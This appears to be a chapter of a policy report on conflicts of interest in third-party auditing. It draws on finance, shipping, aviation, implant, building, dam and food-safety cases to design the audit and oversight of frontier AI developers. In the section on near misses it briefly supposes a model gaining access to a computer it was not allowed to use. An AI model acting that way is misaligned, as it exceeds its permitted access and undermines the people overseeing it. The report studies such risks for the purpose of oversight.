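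Bans on consulting cost auditors income and may drive away firms that earn more from advice than from audits. The evidence that consulting corrupts financial audits is mixed. Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K.R. Subramanyam (2002) found no sign that auditors with larger consulting fees were less willing to warn that a client might fail. At Enron, the audit fee alone gave the auditor a strong incentive to be lenient. Still, an AI auditor shouldn't help design safeguards it will later assess, however small the fee, because it would be judging its own work.

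**Fixed terms** can set a minimum or a maximum. A guaranteed minimum protects an auditor from dismissal after a harsh report, but it also keeps a bad auditor longer. A maximum limits familiarity but wastes what the auditor has learned. When the US Government Accountability Office studied compulsory rotation of audit firms in 2003, large accounting firms expected the first year of a new audit to cost over 20% more. Congress had already declined to require it, although three former heads of the SEC had spoken in favour. Gujarat's three-year maximum didn't prevent widespread false reporting, so rotation is a poor substitute for the other reforms.

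Requiring disclosure is much cheaper. When an American listed company changes its auditor, it must announce the change and describe any recent disagreements with the old one. A similar rule for AI developers would make it more embarrassing to dismiss an auditor for a harsh report. It could also cover auditors that a developer approached but didn't hire, which would expose developers that shop around for a lenient auditor.

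### Choosing a payment model for AI

In an appendix on payment, Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for developers' contracts may start "rubber stamping" what they are shown. They say the money could instead come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, an industry levy, or some mixture. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention because those payers have more reason to want accurate findings. An insurer has that incentive only up to the losses it would have to cover. Brundage and colleagues recommend no single model because the evidence is so limited.

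That caution is reasonable about the source of the money, but there is a stronger case for acting now on who chooses the auditor. A levy or a public fund would do little good if developers could still switch auditors. None of these payment models fully solves the problem of access, because a developer that can't dismiss its auditor can still answer questions slowly or withhold its next model unless the law gives the auditor a right of access.

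Six frontier developers are too few for an experiment like the one in Gujarat, but a government could still use the first compulsory audits to check for bias. It could let each developer choose one auditor, assign a second at random, and give both the same access and the same questions. If the chosen auditors repeatedly reported fewer serious faults than the assigned ones, that would be direct evidence of bias in AI auditing. The six extra audits would cost about $6 million, at roughly $1 million for a moderately thorough audit.

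## Can auditors themselves be rated and held to account?

An auditor chosen and paid by the company it audits may still be honest to protect its reputation. This incentive works only if outsiders eventually learn which auditors are lax, and if lax auditors then lose something they value.

### When a good name is worth protecting

Linda DeAngelo's *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981) makes the classic argument that large audit firms have more reason to be honest than small ones. Taking on a new client is expensive for an auditor, so most of the profit comes in later years, when the auditor knows the business and a rival would have to learn it. DeAngelo assumed that investors can't see directly how good an audit is, and that an auditor caught covering up for one client loses other clients or has to charge them less. Covering up for one client therefore puts the future profits from the others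 at risk, and a large firm has more of those profits to lose.

In the previous section's example, an auditor expected to save $5 million in future fees by hiding a fault and had a 2% chance of exposure. Suppose each of its other clients is worth $10 million and all of them would leave after a scandal. Honesty is then the cheaper choice only if the auditor has more than 25 other clients. With 50, hiding the fault would cost an average of $10 million. A specialist that audited all six frontier developers would have only five other clients, so hiding the fault would cost it an average of $1 million.

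A large accounting firm has thousands of clients, but a bank might keep the firm as its auditor even if the firm's AI team missed a dangerous model. The people who sign an audit may also depend on one client even when their firm doesn't, as Arthur Andersen's Houston office depended on Enron.

Credit rating agencies used the same defence after the 2008 financial crisis, saying that careless ratings would have put their own reputations at too much risk. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) tests this claim with a mathematical model. In the model, investors don't know whether an agency is always honest or honest only when that is profitable, and they revise their opinion as the products it rated succeed or fail. Reputation keeps the agency honest only if enough of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. When complex products become its main business,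 the agency is sometimes too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it always inflates its ratings. This happens because another honest rating adds little to an already good reputation, while sellers will pay a lot for a high rating from an agency that investors trust.

A specialist auditor of frontier models would earn nearly all its income from complex products, so under this model it would be most tempted to cheat when the public trusted it most. Mathis and colleagues recommend putting a central platform between the agencies and the companies they rate. Auditors with plenty of other business would also be less tempted to cheat in this model, as in DeAngelo's, provided that the business isn't consulting for the same developers.

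In the model in *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009), agencies inflate ratings more when many investors take them at face value. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) uses another model to show why complexity encourages companies to shop around for ratings. Honest agencies give similar ratings to simple products but can disagree about complicated ones, so a seller can gain just by collecting several opinions and publishing the best.

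Cole and Cooley's *Rating Agencies* argues that reputation keeps ratings sound, and it blames any failures more on regulators' reliance on ratings than on issuers paying for them. A bank that must by law hold highly rated bonds wants the rating whether or not it is accurate. Compulsory AI audits carry the same danger, because a developer that needs a report to comply with the law does not particularly need a credible one.

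### How ports rate the certifiers of ships

The shipping industry has tried to solve this by publishing certifiers' results. A classification society is a private organisation that writes technical rules for ships and certifies the ships that meet them. The shipowner pays for the certification, and insurers and cargo owners use the certificate to decide whether to trust the ship. Most societies also inspect ships for the flag state, the country where a ship is registered, and issue the safety and pollution certificates that international treaties require. The same surveyor often does both jobs in one visit.

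*Reino de España v. American Bureau of Shipping* (2012), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, describes how classification societies usually inspect ships. Surveyors visit every year, with a fuller inspection halfway through a five-year cycle and the most thorough one at the end. In that last inspection, they enter an oil tanker's tanks and measure the thickness of the steel with ultrasound. The society can demand repairs and withdraw the ship's certificate if the owner doesn't make them.

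Government inspectors then check ships when they call at a port. Canada and most of Europe's coastal states coordinate these checks through the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, or Paris MoU. In 2025 their inspectors inspected ships 16,474 times and detained them 688 times, according to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). For each fault serious enough to detain a ship, the inspector also judges whether the classification society was responsible. A society might be to blame for missing long-standing corrosion, but not for a lifeboat the crew recently damaged. Inspectors held a society responsible in about 100 of the 688 detentions.

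The Paris MoU adds up these cases over three years and compares them with a yardstick of 2% of inspections, leaving a margin for luck. For a society with N inspections, the two limits are:

0.02N ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.02 × 0.98))

A society with more detentions than the upper limit gets a low rating, and one at or below the lower limit gets a high rating. The Phoenix Register of Shipping had eight detentions in 700 inspections. The limits for that many inspections are about 21 and 7, so its rating is medium.

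| Society | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions attributed to it | Rate | Performance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) | 6,270 | 5 | 0.1% | High |
| DNV | 18,350 | 26 | 0.1% | High |
| RINA | 6,878 | 25 | 0.4% | High |
| Intermaritime Certification Services | 78 | 0 | 0% | High |
| Phoenix Register of Shipping | 700 | 8 | 1.1% | Medium |
| Isthmus Bureau of Shipping | 214 | 7 | 3.3% | Medium |
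| Bulgarian Register of Shipping | 273 | 11 | 4.0% | Low |

The rating matters to shipowners because a ship certified by a highly rated society is more likely to count as low-risk, and inspectors visit low-risk ships less often. The Polish Register of Shipping advertised this benefit to customers in *Quality Confirmed*, after regaining its high rating. Without such a reward, publishing ratings could backfire, because owners who wanted a lenient certifier could use them to find one. Ratings of AI auditors would need similar consequences. For instance, government could test models more often when their developers used low-rated auditors, or insurers could charge those developers more.

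The shipping ratings are fairly crude. Intermaritime got a high rating from 78 inspections, but a society exactly at the 2% yardstick would have about a 21% chance of going through that many without a detention. The yardstick is also so lenient that all the largest societies pass easily. In 2025 inspectors blamed societies for more serious faults than in earlier years, and the Paris MoU sees a measurable decline in the quality of some of them, yet the overall pattern of ratings has hardly changed.

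A new method will replace this one on 6 July 2027. According to the Paris MoU's *Information on new RO performance calculation*, inspectors will link each serious fault to the certificate it concerns, and the society that issued it will automatically be held responsible. A society will be rated high if it does better than the average, and low if its detention rate is at least twice the average. This removes an inspector's discretion, which a society could dispute or try to influence. But societies will be blamed for some faults that arose after an honest survey. Their ratings would also stay the same if they all became equally careless.

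### The Erika and the Prestige

In December 1999 the *Erika*, a 24-year-old tanker carrying 30,884 tonnes of heavy fuel oil, broke up in bad weather off Brittany. RINA, an Italian classification society, had certified the ship. According to ITIC, an insurer of maritime businesses, experts working for the French courts blamed severe corrosion in the ballast tanks and said RINA should have been able to detect it during its surveys that year.

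The French courts convicted RINA of causing pollution and also convicted Total, the oil company that had chartered the ship. Total had its own procedure for checking tankers before it hired them. According to the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime rulings, the courts found that Total would have learned the *Erika* was unfit for Atlantic storms if it had followed that procedure properly. Total failed to catch the certifier's mistake even though it was a large, expert customer with its own cargo on board.

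An international convention directs compensation claims for tanker spills to the shipowner and protects most others who work for the ship, unless they acted recklessly and knew that damage would probably result. In 2012 France's highest court held that this protection could cover classification societies, but that one of them, RINA, had lost it by acting recklessly, according to IOPC Funds (2013), an intergovernmental body that compensates spill victims. The courts awarded €203.8 million in damages, including €4.3 million for harm to nature itself (IOPC Funds (2019)). RINA paid €35.8 million, according to ITIC.

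The *Prestige* case ended differently. ABS, an American nonprofit, had certified the tanker since its launch in 1976. In November 2002 its hull failed, and it spilled about 63,200 tonnes of oil off Spain. Spain sued ABS in New York and conceded that it would have to prove recklessness, not just negligence.

Spain had striking evidence against ABS. After the *Erika* sank, ABS proposed that the leading societies require two surveyors at major inspections of older tankers. The rule took effect on 1 July 2001, about six weeks after a major inspection of the *Prestige* at which no more than one surveyor was present at any time. An ABS subsidiary had run computer models of two tankers built to essentially the same plans as the *Prestige*, but ABS didn't give the results to the surveyors who examined the ship. ABS headquarters renewed the ship's certificate after seeing only a summary of the steel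 measurements. ABS had also announced a review of its records on 900 ageing ships but never meaningfully carried it out.

The Second Circuit decided that no reasonable jury could find ABS reckless on this evidence, partly because sister ships can wear differently depending on their cargoes and routes, and partly because no classification society was then using that kind of computer model to survey existing ships. This reasoning makes lawsuits less likely to raise standards, because an auditor is harder to call reckless when its competitors are equally lax. AI auditing has few established practices, so almost any method could look normal.

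The court didn't decide whether a certifier owes anything to a foreign country whose coast is polluted because of its mistakes. A law-firm comment on the case, Block (2012), in *Legal Lookout*, defends the traditional view that surveyors don't guarantee their findings to everyone. A certifier earning a modest fee could hardly promise to pay for every disaster involving the thousands of ships it inspects. Spanish courts put the damage from the *Prestige* spill at about €1.44 billion. But if certifiers never owe strangers anything, the people most at risk from a bad certificate have less power over the certifier than anyone else does.

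France sued ABS separately in 2010. According to another summary in the CML CMI Database, France's highest court in 2019 rejected ABS's claim to share the flag state's immunity from lawsuits. The court explained that such immunity can cover certificates issued on a government's behalf but not classification for a shipowner. In February 2025, 22 years after the ship sank, a court in Bordeaux ruled that France had sued too late, according to the IOPC Funds' *Siniestros que afectan a los FIDAC* (2025). France has appealed. At the time of the Bordeaux ruling, the French courts still hadn't considered whether ABS did its job properly.

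Cases involving deaths can be just as slow. More than 1,000 people died when the ferry *Al-Salam Boccaccio 98* sank in the Red Sea in 2006. The EU's highest court did not confirm until 2020 that victims could sue RINA companies, which had certified the ship, in Italy (Agence Europe's *Italian companies which certified a sinking Panamanian vessel*).

### Too few disasters to count

ABS now has the best score in the Paris MoU's table. Inspectors check its ships about 2,000 times a year, so the score is good evidence of how well ABS catches ordinary faults. It is much weaker evidence of whether ABS would catch a rare, disastrous fault like the one that sank the *Prestige*.

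AI auditors would have far shorter records. Imagine two auditors that each oversee five developers for ten years, or 50 developer-years each. Serious incidents happen at a rate of 1% a year for each developer under the strict auditor and 3% under the lax one. The chances of a clean record are:

- strict auditor: 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%
- lax auditor: 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

If an auditor is initially equally likely to be strict or lax, there is still about a 27% chance that it is lax after ten clean years. Punishing every auditor that has an incident would also be unfair, because by the same reasoning about a third of the auditors with at least one incident would be strict ones that had bad luck.

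Waiting longer helps little. The lax auditor would need about 20 years to have a 95% chance of at least one incident, and by then the strict one would have a 63% chance. The developers, models and auditors' staff would also have changed. With 1,000 port inspections each, by contrast, failure rates of 1% and 3% would produce about 10 and 30 failures, a gap unlikely to be due to chance.

### Scoring the work instead of the outcome

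An overseer can get more data on an auditor's performance by checking its work directly. Back-checks by a second team, like those in Gujarat, are the closest equivalent to port inspections. For AI, developers would have to keep an exact copy of the model and its safeguards, because otherwise a different result might only mean the model had changed. The second team also needs to be at least as skilled as the first. If it fails to break a safeguard that the first auditor broke, that doesn't show the first auditor was wrong.

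Planted faults avoid this ambiguity because the overseer knows what the auditor should find. If the developer cooperates, the overseer could hide a weakness in a test copy of a model, remove a safety record or leave a server badly protected, and check whether the auditor reports it. Suppose the strict auditor finds 90% of such faults and the lax one 50%. If the pass mark is 16 out of 20, the strict auditor would pass about 96% of the time and the lax one about 0.6%, so the overseer would learn more from 20 planted faults than from decades of waiting for incidents.

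American officials use this method at airports, where testers try to carry fake weapons and explosives through security. In 2015 news organisations reported that screeners had missed them in 67 of 70 attempts. Nobody could have inferred this from the lack of hijackings. In AI audits, however, planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, and an auditor that recognises a planted fault will report it without fear of annoying the client, so the results measure honesty only if the auditor can't tell that it is being tested.

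Near misses are more common than disasters and involve real systems. For example, a model might gain access to a computer it wasn't supposed to use before staff noticed and stopped it. But simply counting near misses would punish auditors that look hard and reward those that find nothing. An overseer should ask whether the auditor had already pointed out the weakness that made the incident possible. The overseer also needs developers to have a separate duty to report near misses, because otherwise both they and their auditors would have a reason to keep quiet.

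The overseer can also read the auditor's working papers, as PCAOB inspectors do. This can reveal that an auditor reached the right conclusion only by luck. It suits judgements that are hard to repeat, such as whether a developer's managers take safety warnings seriously. But auditors may learn to produce excellent paperwork without doing better audits, so this method works best alongside the others.

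Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund public assessments of auditors and their work. Money from AI companies would give raters the same conflict of interest that auditors have, because developers could reward raters that favoured lenient auditors. A levy paid to raters regardless of their conclusions would be safer. Raters should also score particular skills, since an auditor can be excellent at computer security and poor at biology.

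### Lost clients, lawsuits and lost licences

A low score holds an auditor to account only if it leads to a penalty. Losing clients is the quickest penalty and needs no court, but it works only if clients want a strict auditor. S&P, Moody's and Fitch kept their dominance of the credit rating market after the 2008 financial crisis, even though S&P agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims over its ratings and Moody's agreed in 2017 to pay about $864 million. Their customers had few alternatives, and many investment rules still referred to their ratings.

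Civil liability can deter bad audits, compensate victims, and let injured people act when a regulator won't. But it is slow and unpredictable, as the shipping cases show, and women with faulty PIP breast implants spent years suing the company that had certified the manufacturer. Unlimited liability for every mistake might leave no AI auditors in business, while the FRONTIER Act's near-immunity for IVOs protects them too much. A sensible compromise would make auditors liable for negligence up to a fixed multiple of their fees, with no limit for recklessness or lies, and require them to insure the capped part. Victims of a catastrophe would still need another source of compensation.

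Hunt (2009), in *Credit Rating Agencies and the "Worldwide Credit Crisis"*, proposes a narrower financial penalty. If a new type of financial product performs so badly that its ratings were clearly poor, the agency would have to hand over its profits from those ratings, unless it had disclosed that they were of low quality. That would reward auditors for admitting uncertainty. AI disasters are too rare to trigger such a rule, but it could instead take an auditor's profit on any audit that a back-check by a second team showed to be badly wrong.

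Withdrawing a licence removes a bad auditor altogether, and the overseer can act before anyone gets hurt. Unlike a loss of clients or a lawsuit, it doesn't depend on customers or victims taking action. But it is the hardest of these penalties to use on a large auditor.

### An auditor too important to close

Six classification societies account for about 87% of the inspections in the Paris MoU's ratings, and DNV alone for about a quarter. If governments stopped recognising DNV overnight, thousands of ships would need new certificates before they could trade normally. Punishing a large accounting firm can be similarly disruptive. In 2005 KPMG admitted to criminal wrongdoing over tax shelters, but American prosecutors let it avoid a trial by paying $456 million and accepting outside monitoring. Andersen's collapse had already left only four large firms, and many people feared that a conviction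 would reduce them to three.

If there were only a handful of qualified AI auditors, each would know that government could hardly manage without it. The threat of closure would then be less believable, and in the calculations above, a penalty deters auditors only if they expect it to be imposed.

Threats of smaller penalties are more believable. EU law allows fines on classification societies of up to 5% of their average yearly turnover from the regulated work, so larger firms can be fined more. An AI overseer could also bar an auditor from taking new clients, as Germany did with EY after Wirecard, or ban the individuals who signed a dishonest report and let their colleagues keep working. Individual bans are especially useful in a small field because most of its few experts can continue to work.

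The overseer should also plan ahead for closing an auditor. Each developer could have a second auditor that already knows its systems, and the overseer could require auditors to keep records in a form that a successor can use. If an auditor lost its licence, its clients' certificates could stay valid for, say, 90 days while their second auditors rechecked the systems, starting with the most dangerous. A government team that could do the most urgent checks would also help, because officials can close a private auditor much more easily when they don't depend on it.

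## Certified products and sites that failed: aircraft, implants, buildings, dams and food

When a certified product or site kills or injures people, investigators can often read the certifier's emails and question its staff, access that outsiders who rate auditors seldom have. Such investigations followed the failures of an airliner, a brand of breast implant, a tower block, a mining dam and two American food producers. The implants injured thousands of women, and the other failures killed more than 700 people. The cases help explain why certifiers miss serious dangers, but they can't show how often this happens.

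### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing employees approved much of the aircraft, so the case isn't an example of third-party auditing. American law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate approvals to a company's staff. Boeing chose and paid about 1,500 employees to check its designs on the FAA's behalf, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

The Boeing 737 MAX was an update of a 1960s design, with larger engines that changed how the plane handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. It relied on a single sensor at a time, so one faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

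Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond to such a fault within about four seconds. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds, and thought the result would have been catastrophic. Some of the employees who represented the FAA knew about this test, but congressional investigators found no evidence that they told the agency. Boeing later made MCAS much more powerful without making sure that key FAA officials knew. It also played down the fact that the software was a new system, partly "to avoid greater FAA scrutiny", according to the investigators' report, which Good Morning America quoted.

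The FAA also performed poorly. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix. The agency reminded pilots how to respond and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames bad assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

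The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and the head of the FAA denied that the certification system was broken. But of the five causes that JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists from the report, "conflicted representation" is hard to dispute. The committee used the term to mean that the delegates owed loyalty to both the FAA and their employer. In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, 39% of the delegates who answered said they had experienced undue pressure.

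Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules for it in a December 2020 law. The FAA must now approve individual delegates, and manufacturers face penalties for interfering with their work. The law also limits what the FAA may delegate before the agency itself has examined a new aircraft's critical safety features. In 2024 an expert panel found that some Boeing employees still feared retaliation for raising safety concerns.

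In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for individual MAX planes. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume, with the FAA and Boeing issuing certificates in alternate weeks. Two months later a judge dismissed the criminal fraud charge against Boeing because prosecutors had agreed to drop it in a deal worth about $1.1 billion.

An AI developer's safety staff would be in much the same position as Boeing's delegates if a law let them approve models on the government's behalf. They would know the models better than any outsider, and their bosses would want the models released on time.

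### PIP breast implants

A company needs a safety certificate to sell a breast implant in the European Union. The certificate comes from a notified body, a certifier that a national government has designated. Most notified bodies are private, and the manufacturer chooses and pays one. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier.

For years PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its documents. Crown Office Chambers' *Success for women affected by PIP implants in recent French Court ruling* reports that up to 400,000 women in as many as 65 countries may have received PIP implants, which ruptured more often than other brands.

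TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. Staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. In that period, the certifier never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested. It argued that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants, according to *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (Medical Xpress, 2015).

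The business records could have exposed the fraud without chemical tests. Suppose a factory makes 50,000 implants a year, each holding 300 grams of gel. It needs 15 tonnes of gel a year. If its invoices show only three tonnes from the approved supplier, most of the implants must contain something else. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland should have noticed an "obvious discrepancy" of this kind (DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021)).

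Surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures, and an informant sent photographs to French health officials. The officials inspected the factory in March 2010 and found the industrial silicone. The authorities had relied on the certificate for years before this inspection exposed the fraud. A French court sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison in 2013.

Courts have disagreed about the women's claims against TÜV Rheinland. A French court held the company liable in 2013, an appeal court cleared it in 2015, and France's highest court reopened the case in 2018. In 2021 the court in Aix ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women. The Paris appeal court ruled the same year on claims by 2,700 women. Their lawyer told Cyprus Mail (2021) that the company would have to compensate victims fully, while TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021) stresses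 that the court dismissed many of the women's claims.

In 2023 the Aix court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). That November, the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, announced in *PIP breast implants* (2023) that courts in Germany had rejected the last claim there, after more than 240 decisions in its favour.

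Part of the disagreement concerns what a notified body had to do, which the EU's highest court considered in 2017 in a case brought by a German woman. DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017) reported that the court had cleared TÜV Rheinland. But *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017) explains that the ruling did more to clarify a notified body's role than to decide liability. The court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to act if they had evidence that a device might break the rules. This gave certifiers an incentive to look less, because finding such evidence would oblige them to act.

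The EU has since removed some of that incentive. In 2013 the European Commission told notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every three years. A 2017 regulation made such visits compulsory, though only once every five years, along with tests on product samples. At that rate PIP might have had about two surprise visits while it was cheating. In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the regulation, partly because manufacturers complain about the cost and delay of certification.

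### Grenfell Tower

Private certification and public inspection both failed before the fire at Grenfell Tower, a London apartment block, killed 72 people on 14 June 2017. A commercial body had certified the panels on the tower's outside walls, and a public inspector had approved the building work.

Each panel was a 3 mm sheet of polyethylene, a plastic that burns easily, between two thin sheets of aluminium. The official inquiry found that the panels were the main reason the fire spread so quickly. Their manufacturer, Arconic, had hired the British Board of Agrément (BBA) to certify them. In 2014 Arconic sent the certificate to the cladding contractor, which passed it on to the main contractor and the architects. *The testing and marketing of key products* (Moore-Bick, Akbor and Istephan, 2024) calls such certificates "a powerful marketing tool", because buyers treated them as independent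 proof that a product met the rules.

Builders could rivet the panels flat to a frame or fold them into hollow trays called cassettes. In December 2004 a French laboratory fire-tested both versions for Arconic, and the cassettes performed far worse. Arconic didn't give the BBA that result, and the BBA's certificate covered both versions, including the cassettes used on Grenfell Tower. According to Moore-Bick and colleagues, Arconic's British sales representative warned senior executives in 2006 that the company had given customers certificates that didn't apply to the products it was selling.

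Arconic's concealment doesn't fully excuse the BBA. The inquiry found that the BBA was too willing to accommodate its customers and didn't follow its own system of checks. The national accreditation body, which was supposed to make sure that certifiers such as the BBA were competent, relied too much on their candour, so accreditation added little scrutiny.

A 1984 law opened building inspection in England to private competition, but a single designated body was the only private inspector until after 1997. By the time Grenfell Tower was refurbished, builders could generally choose either a private inspector or the local council to check that their work met building regulations. The inspector at Grenfell worked for the council, which also owned the tower. He was overworked, and the council certified the finished work in 2016 although the walls broke the regulations. National government had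 also failed to publish the result of a test it commissioned in 2001, in which similar panels burned violently.

This makes Grenfell a poor argument for simply replacing private inspectors with public ones. Councils competed with private inspectors for work and the fees it brought, so both had a reason to be accommodating. The council also owned the tower, a conflict of interest that a private inspector wouldn't have had.

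The Building Safety Act 2022 created a national regulator and ended the choice of inspector for tall residential buildings. In May 2026 the Building Control Independent Panel (2026), which the government had set up after the inquiry, recommended ending that choice for other buildings too. It proposed that a smaller number of public bodies assign an inspector to each project based on skill, capacity and risk. Private firms could still do much of the inspecting.

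The Building Control Independent Panel's reasons resemble the argument for assigning auditors to AI companies. Competition can push fees below the cost of a proper inspection. Only councils can enforce the rules, so a private inspector who finds a serious problem must hand the project over. Some apparently delay doing so because they fear upsetting a client. In some cases, inspectors visited a new house only when it was finished, and missed structural defects. The panel collected these examples from people in the field and didn't measure how common they were. The government agreed with the panel about the problems but promised only further analysis and consultation where needed (UK government's *Building Control Independent Panel report* (2026)).

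More than nine years after the Grenfell Tower fire, nobody has stood trial for the deaths. On 30 September 2026 police sent prosecutors files on 54 people and 20 organisations, including the housing ministry and the council (Designing Buildings' *Grenfell investigation files passed to CPS* (2026)). Prosecutors have promised to decide by June 2027 whether to bring charges, which could include corporate manslaughter and fraud (Reuters' *UK police ask prosecutors to consider manslaughter charges over Grenfell fire* (2026)).

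### The Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding back waste from an iron mine at Brumadinho in Brazil collapsed and killed 270 people. The mine belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest mining companies. About four months earlier, the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German certifier separate from TÜV Rheinland, had declared the dam stable. The certifier's own engineers had seen the danger, whereas the certifiers of PIP's implants and Grenfell's panels could say that their clients had misled them.

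Engineers measure a dam's stability by dividing the strength that holds it up by the forces pushing it towards collapse. A result of 1.0 means the dam is about to fail. Experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3 for the kind of sudden failure that worried them. TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated about 1.09, a safety margin of 9% instead of 30%.

They signed anyway. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse* says they switched to faulty calculation methods so that the dam would pass. This is a campaign group's account, not a court's finding. It also says the subsidiary reported problems with the dam's drainage in March 2018, and that its recommendations were largely ignored.

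Vale chose and paid TÜV SÜD, which also did other engineering work for it. In a May 2018 email, one of the certifier's engineers predicted that Vale would pressure them to sign, as it always did. Brazilian prosecutors allege that Vale had already dropped another engineering firm that wouldn't accept such a low safety margin. If so, this was a clear case of auditor shopping, and TÜV SÜD knew that Vale had dropped the last firm that refused.

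Brazil's mining agency had few inspectors for hundreds of dams and relied heavily on what mining companies reported. It classed the dam as low-risk. After the collapse, the agency said that Vale hadn't properly reported the drainage problems and that it would have taken precautions if it had known. TÜV SÜD's engineers knew about the problems, but they sent their report to Vale, which was paying them.

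Brazil soon banned dams of this design, in which each new section of wall rests partly on the waste behind it. A 2020 law also raised the maximum fine for breaking dam safety rules to 1 billion reais. Engineers had already become more cautious by April 2019, when Vale couldn't renew the stability declarations for 17 of its structures. Some of these may have been unsafe for years, but engineers may also have been afraid to approve some that were sound.

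TÜV SÜD denies liability. One of its lawyers told a Munich court that "the operator of the dam" is responsible for its stability (Engineering News' *Germany's TÜV Süd 'shirking responsibility' over 2019 Brazil dam burst, court hears*). Vale had by then agreed to pay about €6 billion in damages. Around 1,400 claimants want another €600 million from TÜV SÜD, according to their law firm, Pogust Goodhead (*Brumadinho case advances in Germany as court hearing scheduled for May*, 2026). The Munich court held three days of hearings in May 2026 and plans to hear technical experts and witnesses (Pogust Goodhead's *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich*, 2026).

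Criminal proceedings are also slow. A trial of employees of Vale and TÜV SÜD opened in Brazil on 23 February 2026, seven years after the collapse (ECCHR's *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026)). Sixteen employees are accused, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil* (2026), and the hearings are due to run into 2027. Prosecutors in Munich expect to finish their investigation by early 2027. An AI company could release many generations of models in that time, so the threat of such slow punishment may have little influence on an auditor's next report.

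### Peanuts and cantaloupes

American food companies often require their suppliers to have private safety audits, although no general law makes them. Peanut Corporation of America hired the auditing company AIB, which rated its plants in Georgia and Texas "superior" in 2008. Peanut Corporation's products then spread salmonella that sickened nearly 700 people and was blamed for at least nine deaths, according to Medical Xpress' *Private inspections of food companies seen as weak* (2009).

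AIB told the plant when its auditor would come. The auditor specialised in fresh produce and reportedly didn't know that peanuts could easily carry salmonella. Kellogg, which bought the company's peanut paste, expected AIB to review the plant's own test results, a spokeswoman said in Perishable Pundit. Some of those tests had found salmonella. The peanut company's president knew, but told neither his customers nor the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to Food Engineering's *There's plenty of blame to go around*. The written test results that the company gave Kellogg showed no salmonella.

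AIB's president complained that the press was unfair, because another auditor had also given the company a glowing report that year (Food Engineering's *AIB claims mass media left out important information* (2009)). This is a weak defence of AIB, but it suggests that the problem went beyond one careless auditor.

Nestlé had instead sent its own inspectors to Peanut Corporation's plants twice and decided not to buy, according to barfblog's *Why would anyone brag about AIB?* Nestlé would have suffered if its products had made people ill, and its inspectors didn't depend on Peanut Corporation for their fees. Public inspectors did no better than AIB. The FDA had paid state officials to inspect the Georgia plant, and they visited several times without discovering how bad it was.

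A second outbreak, in 2011, killed thirty people. It began at Jensen Farms in Colorado, whose cantaloupes carried the bacterium listeria. The farm had hired the auditing company Primus Labs, which subcontracted the work to Bio Food Safety. In July, shortly before the outbreak, Bio Food Safety's auditor gave the farm's packing plant a score of 96 out of 100 (Meat+Poultry's *Third party food safety audits under scrutiny*).

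After the outbreak, FDA officials found listeria in 13 samples from the equipment and the fruit. Just Food reports that the officials also saw dirty water around the machines, equipment that was hard to clean, and wash water with no disinfectant, some of which an ordinary visitor could have noticed. The auditor had recorded several major and minor deficiencies but still awarded 96 points, so the scoring system was evidently also at fault.

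The auditor largely ignored the FDA's advice on processing melons because it wasn't legally binding. CIDRAP's *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* reports that an earlier comment from the auditor had also influenced the farm's decision to buy new washing equipment. The auditor had therefore acted partly as a consultant, even without a separate consulting contract. A representative of one of the auditing companies told congressional investigators that its audits weren't meant to help clients improve their standards (Associated Press' *Food Facility Audits Largely Ignore FDA Guidance* (2012)), but retailers were using the scores to decide whether food was safe.

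The FDA had never inspected Jensen Farms before the outbreak and had no authority over the farm's auditors. A food safety law signed in January 2011, a few months before people fell ill, created a system for accrediting private auditors, who must tell the FDA at once if they find a serious danger to public health. But the system covers imported food, so it wouldn't have applied to either company. Another bill on private food certification, the Third-Party Certification and Inspection Modernization Act of 2026, has gone to a House committee, according to Congress Docket.

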